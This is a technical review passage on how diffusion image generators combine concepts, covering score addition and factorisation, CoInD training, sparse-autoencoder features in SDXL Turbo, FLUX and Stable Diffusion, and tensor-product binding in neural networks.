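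A test with coloured squares shows the difference this makes. The researchers trained a model on pictures that each showed one square, in one of four colours and at a random location, then added the model's predictions for two colours. Adding red and blue gave a picture with one square of each colour, but adding red and yellow only ever gave a single yellow square. As pixel values, red is (1, 0, 0), blue is (0, 0, 1) and yellow is (1, 1, 0), so red is perpendicular to blue but not to yellow. The theory allows a correct product for red and yellow, but the sampler didn't reach it. A more elaborate sampler didn't help in a related test with rendered objects.

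Adding SDXL's predictions for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" produced a dog in a red hat, while adding those for "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" produced a confused picture. Bradley and colleagues also combined a version of SDXL fine-tuned on 30 photographs of one dog with the original SDXL, prompted for a Van Gogh painting, and got paintings of that dog. Liu and colleagues had earlier found that "a bird" and "a flower" combined badly, but "a horse" and "a yellow flower field" combined well. A bird and a flower can each be the main subject of a picture, whereas a horse usually stands in the foreground and a field fills the background.

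These explanations fit the examples, but they came after the results. Since the theory allows almost any transformation of the picture, researchers can attribute every success to suitable features and every failure to their absence. To predict which prompts will combine, they would have to measure the overlap between concepts before generating any pictures.

### When learned scores fail outside the data

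The guarantees assume exact scores, but a network learns its scores from examples, and the examples may lie far from the desired combination. Soiffer and colleagues separated the resulting estimation error from the sampler's own error by using points in a plane, for which they could calculate the exact scores. Points from condition A had a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and points from condition B had the reverse. The background had the same variance v in both directions. The correct combination then has, in each direction, a variance of

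1 / (1/10 + 1/1 − 1/v).

If v is 1 or 10, each condition changes only one direction of the background, so the condition for factorisation holds. At v = 1, the combination has a variance of 10 in both directions. A typical point, such as (3.2, 3.2), is more than three standard deviations from the centre of A in one direction and from the centre of B in the other, so few training examples lie nearby. At v = 10, the combination is concentrated near the centre, where there are many examples.

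The table shows the distance between points generated by ordinary denoising with the summed score and points from the correct combination. A distance of zero would be a perfect match. The columns give the number of training examples.

| v | Factorised? | Correct variance | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 20 | No | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
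| 1 | Yes | 10.00 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| 1.1 | No | 5.24 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The contrast is partly due to scale, because the distance grows with the spread of the points. Dividing the errors at 10,000 examples by the spread of the correct combination gives 0.07 for v = 10 and 0.12 for v = 1, which is a real loss of accuracy but not a severe one.

Correcting the sampler greatly increased the error when the scores were learned. The researchers used Feynman-Kac correction, which also runs candidates in parallel and copies the better ones. At v = 1.1, correcting with 256 candidates reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.08 with exact scores, but raised it from 0.85 to 2.83 with scores learned from 10,000 examples. At v = 1, where the sampler needs no correction, the correction left the error at 0.11 with exact scores but raised it from 0.39 to 2.82 with learned scores.

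The correction calculates each candidate's weight from the model's scores. When the distributions are factorised and the scores are exact, all the weights are equal. Errors in learned scores make the weights unequal, so the procedure favours candidates for which the model is wrong. The correction did help learned scores where training examples were plentiful, reducing the error from 0.10 to 0.07 at v = 20.

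Using one network for all the conditions usually reduced the error. At v = 1 with 10,000 examples, a single model had an error of 0.39, while separate models for A, B and the background had an error of 0.76, although both setups had learned the individual distributions equally well. Soiffer and colleagues suggest that shared weights keep the models' errors more consistent with the sum. Separate models did better in one test, which had many candidates and clusters of points far from the training data.

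The researchers also trained models on realistic pictures of rooms and combined a couch with either a framed painting or a coffee table. The painting hangs on the wall, while the table has to share floor space with the couch. When pictures with both objects were common in training, adding the scores mostly produced correct pictures of the couch and painting but often failed for the couch and table. The correction fixed many of these failures. When such pictures made up less than 2% of the training data, the couch and painting appeared together only occasionally in the generated pictures, and the couch and table never did. The correction then mainly made the pictures more distorted. The researchers showed sample pictures without success rates, but the pattern matches the results for points.

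Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in settings like these, no change to the sampler can efficiently fix an ordinary diffusion model. The experiments with held-out digit pairs and several rendered objects show that the problem doesn't affect every new combination. A likely reason is that a picture can be new as a whole while each of its regions is familiar. Bradley proved that a model's distribution factorises by region exactly when the score at each pixel depends only on the pixels in its region and that region's condition. A network with this property can give accurate scores for a new arrangement of familiar parts. The network in the tests with points was fully connected, so its design had no bias towards treating the two directions separately.

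### Training the predictions to add up

Missing combinations also distort the predictions for single concepts. Suppose the digit 4 appears in only two colours during training. Given "4", a model that learns the data perfectly will generate a 4 in one of those colours, so its prediction for the digit also contains information about colour. That information conflicts with the prediction for a third colour when the two predictions are added.

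Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *CoInD*, added a penalty to the usual training loss to prevent this. For a randomly chosen pair of factors, it measures how far the joint prediction is from the sum:

‖s_AB − s_A − s_B + s‖².

They illustrate the effect with four clusters of points at the corners of a square, of which the model sees only three, at (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). With ordinary training, the summed scores produce points between the two clusters at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If the model satisfies the penalty exactly, the centre of the missing cluster must be

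(1, −1) + (−1, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1, 1),

which is the correct corner.

The table compares ordinary training with CoInD on combinations of factor values absent from the training or fine-tuning data. It gives the percentage of pictures in which classifiers found all the requested values.

| Pictures | Request | Ordinary training | CoInD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Joint | 33.1 | 68.8 |
| Coloured digits | Sum | 7.4 | 52.4 |
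| Shapes3D | Joint | 95.9 | 99.6 |
| Shapes3D | Sum | 51.6 | 91.1 |
| Faces | Joint | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Faces | Sum | 10.6 | 8.8 |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Joint | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| Faces, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Sum | 14.2 | 49.2 |

The coloured digits came in 19 of 100 possible combinations. Shapes3D shows simple objects in a room and has six factors. The face collection had no smiling men, although Stable Diffusion had probably been trained on many images of them before the researchers fine-tuned it.

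With ordinary training, the sum did much worse than the joint request on coloured digits. Doan and colleagues found the opposite for pairs of digits, but each digit in their pictures had its own half, whereas a digit and its colour occupy the same pixels. The sum was unreliable even when training included every combination but some were more common than others. In that case, ordinary training reached 99.98% with joint requests and 86.1% with the sum, and CoInD raised the latter to 99.95%.

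CoInD also improved accuracy on requests that exclude a value. For coloured digits with some combinations missing from training, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 53.3% when the request excluded colours, and from 33.9% to 52.6% when it excluded digits. For ordinary combinations, accuracy varied widely around the average, with CoInD drawing some unseen digit-colour pairs correctly more than 90% of the time and others almost never.

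CoInD had mixed results on faces. When the sum combined "smiling" and "male", it scored slightly below ordinary training and well below a pair of separate models, which reached 24.2%. But its pictures were closer to real photographs of smiling men by a standard measure of realism, and strengthening the smile made it easier for the classifier to detect.

The penalty also has a theoretical drawback, because it applies at every noise level, but when factors affect the same pixels, even the exact scores of noisy pictures are not necessarily additive. The method needs labelled factors, and developers have to retrain the model whenever they add a new value.

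### Additive predictions and internal codes

When adding predictions successfully combines concepts, the model's learned distributions are roughly factorised, at least for the concepts tested. This is a property of the model's output that networks with very different internal codes can share. The paintings of the dog came from adding the predictions of two networks, so neither network had to contain a reusable code for both the dog and the style. A network that stored a separate, unrelated pattern for every request could also produce predictions that combine correctly when added, if each prediction was accurate.

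A failed sum is equally weak evidence against a factorised code. On Shapes3D, the ordinary model drew 95.9% of unseen combinations correctly from joint requests but only 51.6% from the sum of its separate predictions. It could therefore combine the values inside the network even when the sum failed. The training data alone can cause such a failure. If everyone who smiles in the training pictures is a woman, a model with a perfectly separate code for smiling should still draw women when the request mentions only a smile.

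## Finding separate features inside large text-to-image models

To learn whether a model has a separate code for smiling, researchers have to look at its activations. In a small model with two factors, they can map the activations for every possible picture, as Liang and colleagues did. That is impossible for a large text-to-image model, which can draw too many different pictures, and nobody has a complete list of the factors to look for. Since 2024, researchers have therefore applied sparse autoencoders to image generators. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries, usually called features, from a large learned dictionary. Training doesn't guarantee that a feature corresponds to a concept, so researchers have to check this separately.

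### From an activation to a short list of features

The first step is to collect activations. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) ran 1.5 million captions through SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that can generate an image in a single denoising step. The layers they studied work on a 16 by 16 grid, so each block of layers produced 256 vectors per image, or 384 million in total. Each vector has 1,280 entries and is the block's output minus its input at one grid position.

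An encoder then scores every feature in the dictionary, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from the features with the highest scores:

s = TopK(W_enc·(h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec·s + b

Here h is the activation, b and c are learned constants, and TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction f of one feature. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the error ‖h − ĥ‖². An extra term in the loss revives "dead" features, which never reach the top k.

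The dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation vector has entries, because researchers expect the network to use superposition. In a small example, activations have two entries and the dictionary has three features: fur at (1, 0), stripes at (0, 1) and metal at (−0.6, −0.8). For simplicity, each feature's score is its inner product with the activation, and the encoder keeps up to two positive scores. For the activation (2, 1), the scores are 2 for fur, 1 for stripes and −2 for metal. The encoder keeps the first two, and the decoder returns 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (2, 1), the original activation. For (−1.2, −1.6), only metal has a positive score, and the reconstruction is again exact.

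The method fails when overlapping features occur together. A robot with two parts fur and one part metal has the activation (1.4, −0.8). Its scores are 1.4 for fur, −0.8 for stripes and −0.2 for metal, so the encoder misses the metal. A trained encoder can reduce such errors by using separate weights and constants.

To interpret a feature, researchers look at the pictures and positions where it is most active. To test whether it affects the image, they add its direction to the activations while the model is drawing:

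h′ = h + a·f

A positive value of a switches the feature on or strengthens it, and a negative value weakens it. The researchers set a separately for each position, so they can change one part of the picture. They keep the prompt and the starting noise the same, so any change in the picture comes from the intervention. They also leave the rest of h unchanged instead of replacing it with the decoder's imperfect reconstruction.

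Many models strengthen the effect of the prompt by running the network with and without it at every step and exaggerating the difference between the outputs. A feature added to both runs largely cancels out, so in the original SDXL, Surkov's group added the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

### First results on SDXL Turbo

Daujotas had earlier applied a sparse autoencoder to CLIP's image embeddings and fed the edited embeddings to a generator. Surkov and colleagues instead studied activations inside a generator, SDXL Turbo. It has 11 cross-attention blocks, and they chose the four whose removal changed the picture most. They trained dictionaries of 5,120 features for each block, and their best dictionaries kept 160 features active at each position.

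Many features had a recognisable effect. One added tiger stripes to both a cat and a pirate's face. In a picture of a sloth professor wearing a tuxedo at a barbecue party, weakening one feature removed strings of lights, and weakening another changed the type of suit. Some features did not correspond exactly to words in the prompt. One was active on the tuxedo, but the pictures that activated it most showed costumed characters in festive scenes.

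The researchers also built a benchmark from 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a request for a cute, big-eyed pig and the same request for a bunny. They generated both pictures from the same noise and located the animals with a segmentation program. They then added the features most typical of the pig to the bunny picture and subtracted those most typical of the bunny. For the same amount of change, this brought the picture closer to the other prompt than transferring single neurons did. The exception was deleting objects, which often moved elsewhere in the picture instead of disappearing.

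Copying the pig's whole activation vectors into the bunny picture, without any dictionary, also worked well. As the researchers transferred more features, the sparse autoencoder's results approached those of this simple method. The dictionary therefore gives finer control, but changing a picture through its activations doesn't require finding the right list of features.

Most features for changing colour, material, background or style came from one late block, and most features for changing objects came from the block before it. EPFL's *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, the project's demonstration page, proposes that a third block determines what the picture shows. That block had a strong effect in the researchers' manual experiments but supplied few features in the benchmark. If object and colour features come mostly from different blocks, the model encodes objects and colours at least partly separately.

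### Layout first, style later

SDXL Turbo can generate an image in a single step, but most diffusion models need many. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, studied how features change over 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate dictionaries of 5,120 features for three blocks near the middle of the U-Net, at the beginning, middle and end of denoising. At most 20 features were active at each position.

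They labelled the features automatically. Detection and segmentation programs marked the objects in 40,000 generated pictures, and a feature received the label "dog" if the area where it was active and the area of a dog met a threshold of 0.5 for intersection over union, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

With these labels, the researchers could predict the layout of a picture from the activations in the first step. The predicted and actual regions had an average intersection over union of about 0.26, equivalent to two regions of equal size overlapping across about 41% of each one's area. The prediction was rough, but at this step the model's own estimate of the finished picture contained nothing recognisable.

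They then tried to move objects and change styles at different points in the generation process, using the network's middle block. To move an object, they strengthened its features in one quarter of the picture and weakened them elsewhere, so random placement would succeed 25% of the time. They tested ten objects this way. To change the style, they strengthened a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings across the whole picture.

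| Time of the edit | Object in the requested quarter | Closer to the requested style | Overall change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| End | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

The last column gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, for the style edits. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, while late ones changed little except fine texture. Layout edits in the middle of denoising no longer moved objects, but they could change the object already in a given place. In one picture, strengthening "book" in the upper left turned a teacup into a book and left the original book where it was.

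The contrast between the stages is probably real, but the comparison has weaknesses. The researchers counted any increase in similarity to the style, however small, as a success. They picked the style features for the middle stage by hand, then matched features at the other stages to these by label, which favours the middle stage. They also made early layout edits ten times as strong as middle-stage ones, but the weaker middle-stage edits already distorted the pictures, so more strength would probably not have helped.

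The interpretation of a feature depends on the step of generation, because features with the same label can control different things at different steps. For example, a feature labelled "dog" can determine where the dog will be at the first step, but not halfway through.

### A larger model with a narrower range of activations

Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) examined FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters, in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*. They concentrated on the eighteenth of the model's "double blocks", which process image and text together, and trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 64,000 features, 64 of them active at a time. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, because a few dozen directions contained most of the variation in the activations and the autoencoder could achieve a low error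 by reconstructing only those. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced the share of dead features to below 30%.

The researchers then had a vision-language model describe each feature from the pictures that activated it most, and tested whether the description could be used to recognise further examples. The features scored better than the network's neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

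Steering worked only when the prompt already suited the feature. A feature for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". A freely reusable part should affect both. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature has little effect at this layer unless earlier layers have prepared a related picture. Surkov's group found something similar in SDXL Turbo, where detail features worked well in a suitable context but produced abstract shapes from an empty prompt.

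### Following one feature through denoising

When each denoising step has its own dictionary, it is hard to tell whether a feature at step 10 is the same as one at step 30. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one dictionary on whole sequences of activations, recorded from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six times during denoising. The dictionary has 3,840 features, of which about 50 are active for the sequence at each position.

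Successive activations are so similar that an ordinary autoencoder would mostly describe what stays the same. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the one before and kept the part that it failed to predict:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢ·aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Suppose stripes appear at the third recorded time and persist in every later activation. If the linear prediction carries them forward, they appear only in the remainder for the third time, so a feature for stripes can be tied to the time they first appeared.

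At the same sparsity, the new dictionary explained 31% of the variance in these remainders, compared with 18% for one trained on the raw sequences, but it explained less of the variance in the raw activations (47% compared with 58%). Its features were more specific in time. For 59% of them, at least three fifths of the measured change occurred in just one of the five intervals, compared with 37% of the other dictionary's features.

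As a causal test, the researchers switched the prompt partway through denoising and could identify when the switch happened from the few features that changed most. The method matched the alternatives at steering images, and the features it found in a diffusion transformer were also specific to certain denoising steps.

*SharedSAE* (2026) uses a single dictionary for all the attention blocks of a U-Net and all denoising steps. The paper found that a concept's main features can change from block to block, and that styles are spread over many features. Intervening on one selected set of features could still erase objects, nudity and styles.

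### Finding the feature for a request

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets users search a dictionary of thousands of features with words, so someone who wants a red dress can find which feature to change. For each feature, the method takes the 64 image patches that activate that feature most and averages their embeddings from SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP. It then picks the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of the request. Searching for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses, so a second version first subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of the request, which leaves mainly the colour.

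Researchers trained 150 autoencoders on activations from five layers in each of two fast diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. One autoencoder's dictionary contained at least 14,976 features. Some autoencoders reconstructed the activations accurately while using only a small part of their dictionary, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a rich set of features.

The steering benchmark had 1,000 cases, such as changing an object's colour or material. Xu and colleagues added a single feature, usually from a middle layer, within the object's outline. For comparison, they generated the desired picture and used the full difference between its activations and those of the original. In the best setting, one feature achieved 86% of the improvement from the full difference.

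That is strong evidence that single directions can control specific attributes, but the figure is optimistic because the researchers tried several strengths for each case and chose the best. In one example, doubling the strength didn't improve the dress but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture. They also used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the pictures, so its selection errors could have inflated the scores.

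Another approach is to learn which features belong to a named concept. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, point out that a smile changes the mouth, cheeks and eyes together, so the feature that is most active on smiling faces may stand for any of these. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the narrowest layer of diffusion models that generate faces, churches or animals without text prompts. For each concept, they used 1,000 real images to learn a linear map from the features to a change in the activations, and selected the features with the largest weights.

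He and colleagues evaluated the edits by dividing the average change in the desired attribute by the average change in all the others. For smiling, the ratio was 4.47, compared with 3.36 for the best of five editing methods. For a big nose it was 1.06, compared with 1.04, so the edit changed the nose only slightly more than it changed the other attributes on average. The results varied widely between pictures. Because the map was trained to produce each edit, a successful edit shows that the activations allow fairly separate control of smiling, but not that the model had already assigned smiling to those features.

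### Comparing real and generated pictures

Researchers can also use a dictionary to find which concepts a generator draws too rarely or too often. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) had four generators (Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky) draw new pictures from the captions of real ones. They encoded both sets of pictures with DINOv2, an image-recognition model, and decomposed the results with a dictionary of 32,000 features.

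For each feature k, they compared its average strength in the generated pictures, ḡₖ, with its average strength in the real ones, r̄ₖ:

δₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(r̄ₖ − ḡₖ))

A δ of 0.5 means the averages are equal. The researchers call a concept suppressed if δ is below 0.1 and exaggerated if it is above 0.9. Both thresholds correspond to a difference of about 2.2 in average strength. Suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, while exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds.

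The fixed thresholds can miss concepts. If a concept's average strength in real pictures is 1, δ is still 0.27 when the generator never draws it. Captions could also cause the differences, since a generator is unlikely to draw a bird feeder that the caption doesn't mention.

More importantly, the features come from DINOv2, not the generators. The method gives researchers a list of concepts to investigate, but as with the blue pandas, they would have to study the generator itself to learn whether it lacks a code for bird feeders or has one that the prompt fails to activate.

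### Writing a concept as a mixture of words

Before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to diffusion models, Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, had built a dictionary from the model's own vocabulary. Their method, Conceptor, replaces a concept such as "crane" with a weighted sum of word vectors:

w* = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + αₙwₙ

The words come from the roughly 50,000 tokens that Stable Diffusion's text encoder recognises, and no weight may be negative. For each concept, the researchers generated 100 pictures and trained a small network to weight the tokens so that their weighted sum would help Stable Diffusion remove noise from those pictures. They kept the 50 tokens with the highest weights.

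Unlike the features of a sparse autoencoder, these parts have names from the start. They are specific to one concept and describe the input to the text encoder, not the workings of the generator. The researchers tested each word's contribution by changing its weight or removing it, then regenerating the image from the same noise.

These experiments showed that two meanings of a word can mix within a single object. The sum for "crane" included "stork", and reducing the weight of "stork" changed the structure of the construction crane in the picture. The crane looked like the machine, but the bird had influenced its shape. If "crane" had activated a single discrete symbol for one meaning, the other should not have affected the picture. For "big apple", both meanings appeared separately, as an apple in New York City.

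Other sums relied on visual similarity or famous examples. A snake could be written as "twisted" plus "gecko". The sum for "president" included "Trump", and removing "Trump" made the president in one picture look more like Obama.

Across 188 concepts, the sums reproduced the original pictures more closely than the alternatives Chefer and colleagues tested. But a sum can produce the right pictures even if the model doesn't use it, and the model may never add "twisted" to "gecko" when it receives the word "snake". The crane example is more convincing, because the pictures generated from the ordinary word "crane" already had a shape that depended on the bird.

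### Why sparse features need not be symbols

A sparse autoencoder produces a short list of active features even if the activations contain no categories, so a dictionary of sparse features does not show that the model itself uses discrete symbols.

Suppose that a network represents hue as a circle, with every position on the circle equally common. Give an autoencoder eight directions, spaced 45° apart, and allow only one to be active at a time. No hue is more than 22.5° from the nearest direction. If the active feature's strength is the cosine of the angle between them, the dictionary explains on average

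½ + sin(45°) / (π/2) ≈ 0.95

of the variance. A researcher would find eight clean features that looked like red, orange, yellow and so on, although the code is perfectly continuous. The boundaries between them would come from the autoencoder.

A feature's strength is also continuous. As Tinaz and colleagues strengthened the feature in the middle of denoising, the cartoon look became more intense. In SDXL Turbo, weakening one feature gave blue and strengthening it gave orange, so it behaved more like a colour axis than an on/off switch. Objects might behave differently, and a gradual shift like the one from cube to sphere could test this.

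A method that always keeps k features active also makes their number artificial. Tinaz and colleagues found features that were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect the autoencoder uses these to reduce its error when it lacks enough meaningful features. They also found several features active on the same bowl of food. These could represent different properties, such as "food" and "round", or be duplicates.

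The choice of method affects which features are found. Shabalin and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a dictionary made of actual activation vectors. Both were about equally easy to interpret, but the autoencoder found more objects, such as hats and faces, while the other method found more colours, textures and regions. Yeung and colleagues use a reversible linear transformation, which neither adds nor removes information but still changes which features the autoencoder learns. Good reconstruction alone therefore does not show that a dictionary is the model's unique set of features.

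*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which separate training runs of the same method produced different dictionaries. It also discusses feature splitting and absorption. Splitting occurs when a general feature, such as "red", divides into narrower ones, such as "red fabric" and "red paint". Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a "strawberry" feature may include the colour, so "red" stays inactive on strawberries.

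Training an autoencoder to use few active features leads to absorption, because one feature for a red strawberry can replace separate features for colour and fruit. The autoencoder can therefore find features that combine concepts even when the network represents those concepts separately. Dictionary methods may thus make a code look more discrete and less factorised than it is.

The learned features may also miss part of what the model represents. With 20 active features, the autoencoders of Tinaz and colleagues explained 45% to 65% of the variance in activations computed with a prompt. The unexplained variance could be unimportant, but in CLIP's text embeddings, the small remainder that concept vectors didn't explain encoded which attributes belonged to which objects.

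Interventions remain the best evidence that features matter, and they show that later layers respond to these directions. But a strong push along a direction can produce a smile or a tiger texture even if the model normally draws it in another way. Xu and colleagues cite research on language models that found the features that detect a concept aren't always the ones that produce it.

The results so far support the idea that these models encode concepts as many partly reusable directions. The tiger texture worked on a man and a cat, and single features could recolour clothes. The anime feature depended on the prompt, which suggests this reuse has limits. Few experiments tested whether a feature has distinct states, and those that varied a feature's strength mostly found gradual change.

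### Features defined in advance

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding what the features stand for before training. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) did this for the text embeddings of Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They wrote 1,500 prompts from a list of concepts, such as blond hair, blue eyes, a boat or a coffee cup, and gave each concept its own block of ten numbers. The block is zero when the concept is absent and takes the same learned values whenever the concept is present. A linear decoder reconstructs the text embedding from all the blocks.

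A block always has the same values, so the decoder always turns it into the same vector. The reconstructed embedding is therefore a sum of one fixed vector per concept, which makes it linearly factorised by design. This removes doubt about what a feature means and allows a direct test of recombination.

For certain settings, the training prompts included no characters with both blond hair and blue eyes. The researchers took prompts for brown-haired characters with blue eyes in those settings, replaced the vector for brown hair with the one for blond hair, and passed the result to the generator. The hair colour was correct in all of the more than 50 pictures, but the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture.

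This shows that the generator accepts sums of reusable parts as text embeddings, as Trager and colleagues had found with their "ideal words". But the combination was new only to the autoencoder, since Stable Diffusion had almost certainly seen people with blond hair and blue eyes. El Harzli and colleagues also acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. It is always the second word in their example prompts, and the text embedding lists the token vectors in order, so changing the colour may have been little more than replacing a word. A harder test would use prompts with varied wording and concepts that change each other's appearance.

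### Counting how often features meet

Features from a dictionary often overlap, which might suggest that the model will confuse them. Costa and Tolooshams argue that the angle between two features is not enough to judge this. Their measure, effective interference, also takes into account how often the features are active together and how strongly:

Iᵢⱼ = (fᵢ·fⱼ)·πᵢⱼ·Mᵢⱼ

The first factor is the overlap between the directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of cases in which both features are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths in those cases. In the example with fur, stripes and metal, stripes and metal have an overlap of −0.8, but their effective interference is zero if they never occur together. Fur and metal overlap less, at −0.6, but if they occur together in 1% of cases with an average product of 2, their effective interference is −0.6 × 0.01 × 2 = −0.012. The negative sign means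 the two contributions partly cancel.

Costa and Tolooshams tested the measure on autoencoders for a small language model and for handwritten digits. Autoencoders with the strictest constraints on the encoder reduced overlap mainly between features that were active together. More flexible ones could keep overlaps in which features reinforced each other. This fits the finding of Prieto and colleagues that sharing directions can help a model represent related words. Many overlapping features in a dictionary therefore aren't necessarily a sign of aliasing.

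The measure is less reassuring for new combinations. If two concepts never occurred together in the data, πᵢⱼ is zero and so is their effective interference, however much their directions overlap. But the overlap has an effect when a prompt combines them. The average over familiar pictures contains no information about a blue panda, so to predict how a generator will handle one, researchers would have to estimate how strongly the "blue" and "panda" features would both be active in that picture.

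## How models attach attributes and relations to the right objects

A generator can draw a blue panda by activating its features for "blue" and "panda" together. But if the prompt also mentions a red car, the model must represent which of the two is blue. Simply adding the concept vectors loses this pairing, but multiplying each attribute's vector by its object's vector before adding can preserve it.

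### Binding by multiplication

Paul Smolensky introduced tensor product representations in 1987 as a way for neural networks to store symbolic structures in vectors, and developed them in a longer paper in 1990. A structure has fillers, which are its contents, and roles, which are the places those contents occupy. Each filler and each role has its own vector. The code for the whole structure is the sum of the tensor products of each filler vector with its role vector.

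For a red cube and a blue sphere, let the colours be the fillers and the shapes the roles, with these vectors:

red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), cube = (1, 1), sphere = (1, −1).

The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the first vector by every number in the second and arranges the results in a grid. With a slash between the rows, the code for the scene is

red ⊗ cube + blue ⊗ sphere = [1 1 / 0 0] + [0 0 / 1 −1] = [1 1 / 1 −1].

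A blue cube and a red sphere give [1 −1 / 1 1], so the two scenes have different codes.

We recover the cube's colour by multiplying each row by the cube vector, number by number, and adding up the products. The first row gives 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, and the second gives 1×1 + (−1)×1 = 0. Dividing (2, 0) by the squared length of the cube vector, which is 2, gives (1, 0), the vector for red. The sphere's colour adds nothing to the result because the sphere vector is perpendicular to the cube vector.

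Overlapping roles make this step more sensitive to noise. Suppose the cube vector is (1, 0) and the sphere vector is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the cube vector now gives (1, 0.6), which is red mixed with 0.6 times as much blue. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead cancels the sphere and gives exactly red. But this vector is 1.25 times as long as the cube vector, so it increases any noise in the code by a quarter. If the roles' cosine similarity were 0.95 instead of 0.6, cancelling the sphere would more than triple the noise.

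A tensor product code is factorised, but it can look conjunctive. The similarity of two products is

(f₁ ⊗ r₁)·(f₂ ⊗ r₂) = (f₁·f₂)·(r₁·r₂),

so if the vectors for cube and sphere are perpendicular, the codes for a red cube and a red sphere are perpendicular too, despite the shared colour. The code reuses the vector for red and the rule for combining it with a shape, and the finished patterns need not resemble each other. With ten colours and ten shapes, all perpendicular, the code takes up 100 numbers, as many as a conjunctive code with a perpendicular pattern for every pair. But the network has to learn only 20 vectors instead of 100 patterns.

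Shapes can't serve as roles if the scene contains two cubes, because both colours would fill the same role. Roles such as "first object" and "second object" avoid this problem.

### Products in sequence and language models

Ordinary networks have no built-in step that computes tensor products. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether training leads them to equivalent codes anyway. (Smolensky is one of the authors.) Their method, DISCOVER, starts from a guess about the fillers and roles in each input. It then fits the formula

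E ≈ W·(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to the network's own vectors E, where W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Finally, it puts the formula's vectors in place of the network's and checks whether the rest of the network still gives the right answer.

In one test, ten small recurrent networks learned to reverse lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was defined by its distance from both ends of the list, the formula's vectors produced the correct output at least 99.98% of the time in every network. The method failed when every letter had the same role, which reduces the formula to a plain sum. Defining roles by the neighbouring letters worked less well than defining them by distance from both ends, even though it allowed 729 roles instead of 21, so the fit didn't come from flexibility alone.

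The researchers then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. They replaced the vectors for the variable part of each prompt in all 25 layers. With roles tailored to each task, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They could also edit single parts of the code, with an average success rate of 90% across 31 kinds of edit. For example, in a prompt about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they subtracted "polite" in its old role and added it in the new one, and the model responded as if the economists were polite.

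A formula with enough free parameters could store a separate vector for each pair of filler and role. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues omitted some pairs when fitting the formula, such as the letter C in third place. For nearly all the networks, the formula still predicted usable vectors for the missing pairs, which would be possible only if the network encoded different pairs systematically.

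However, the network itself had been trained on those pairs. McCoy and colleagues point out that a network might form systematic codes only for combinations in its training data and fail on new ones. The method also depends on the experimenter's choice of roles, and it can't distinguish tensor products from several related schemes that it can imitate.

These experiments cover sequence and language models, not image generators, but they are indirectly relevant because some generators use a language model as their text encoder. FLUX.2, for example, uses a text encoder from the Qwen3 family, and a version of Qwen3 was one of the seven language models in the study. For all seven, the formula closely matched the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list, and this vector contained much of the order of the preceding words. A separate network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's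 actual vectors at a middle layer, but 96% from the formula's versions of them. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's encoding is a noisy approximation of a symbolic one.

### Sums and products in embedding models

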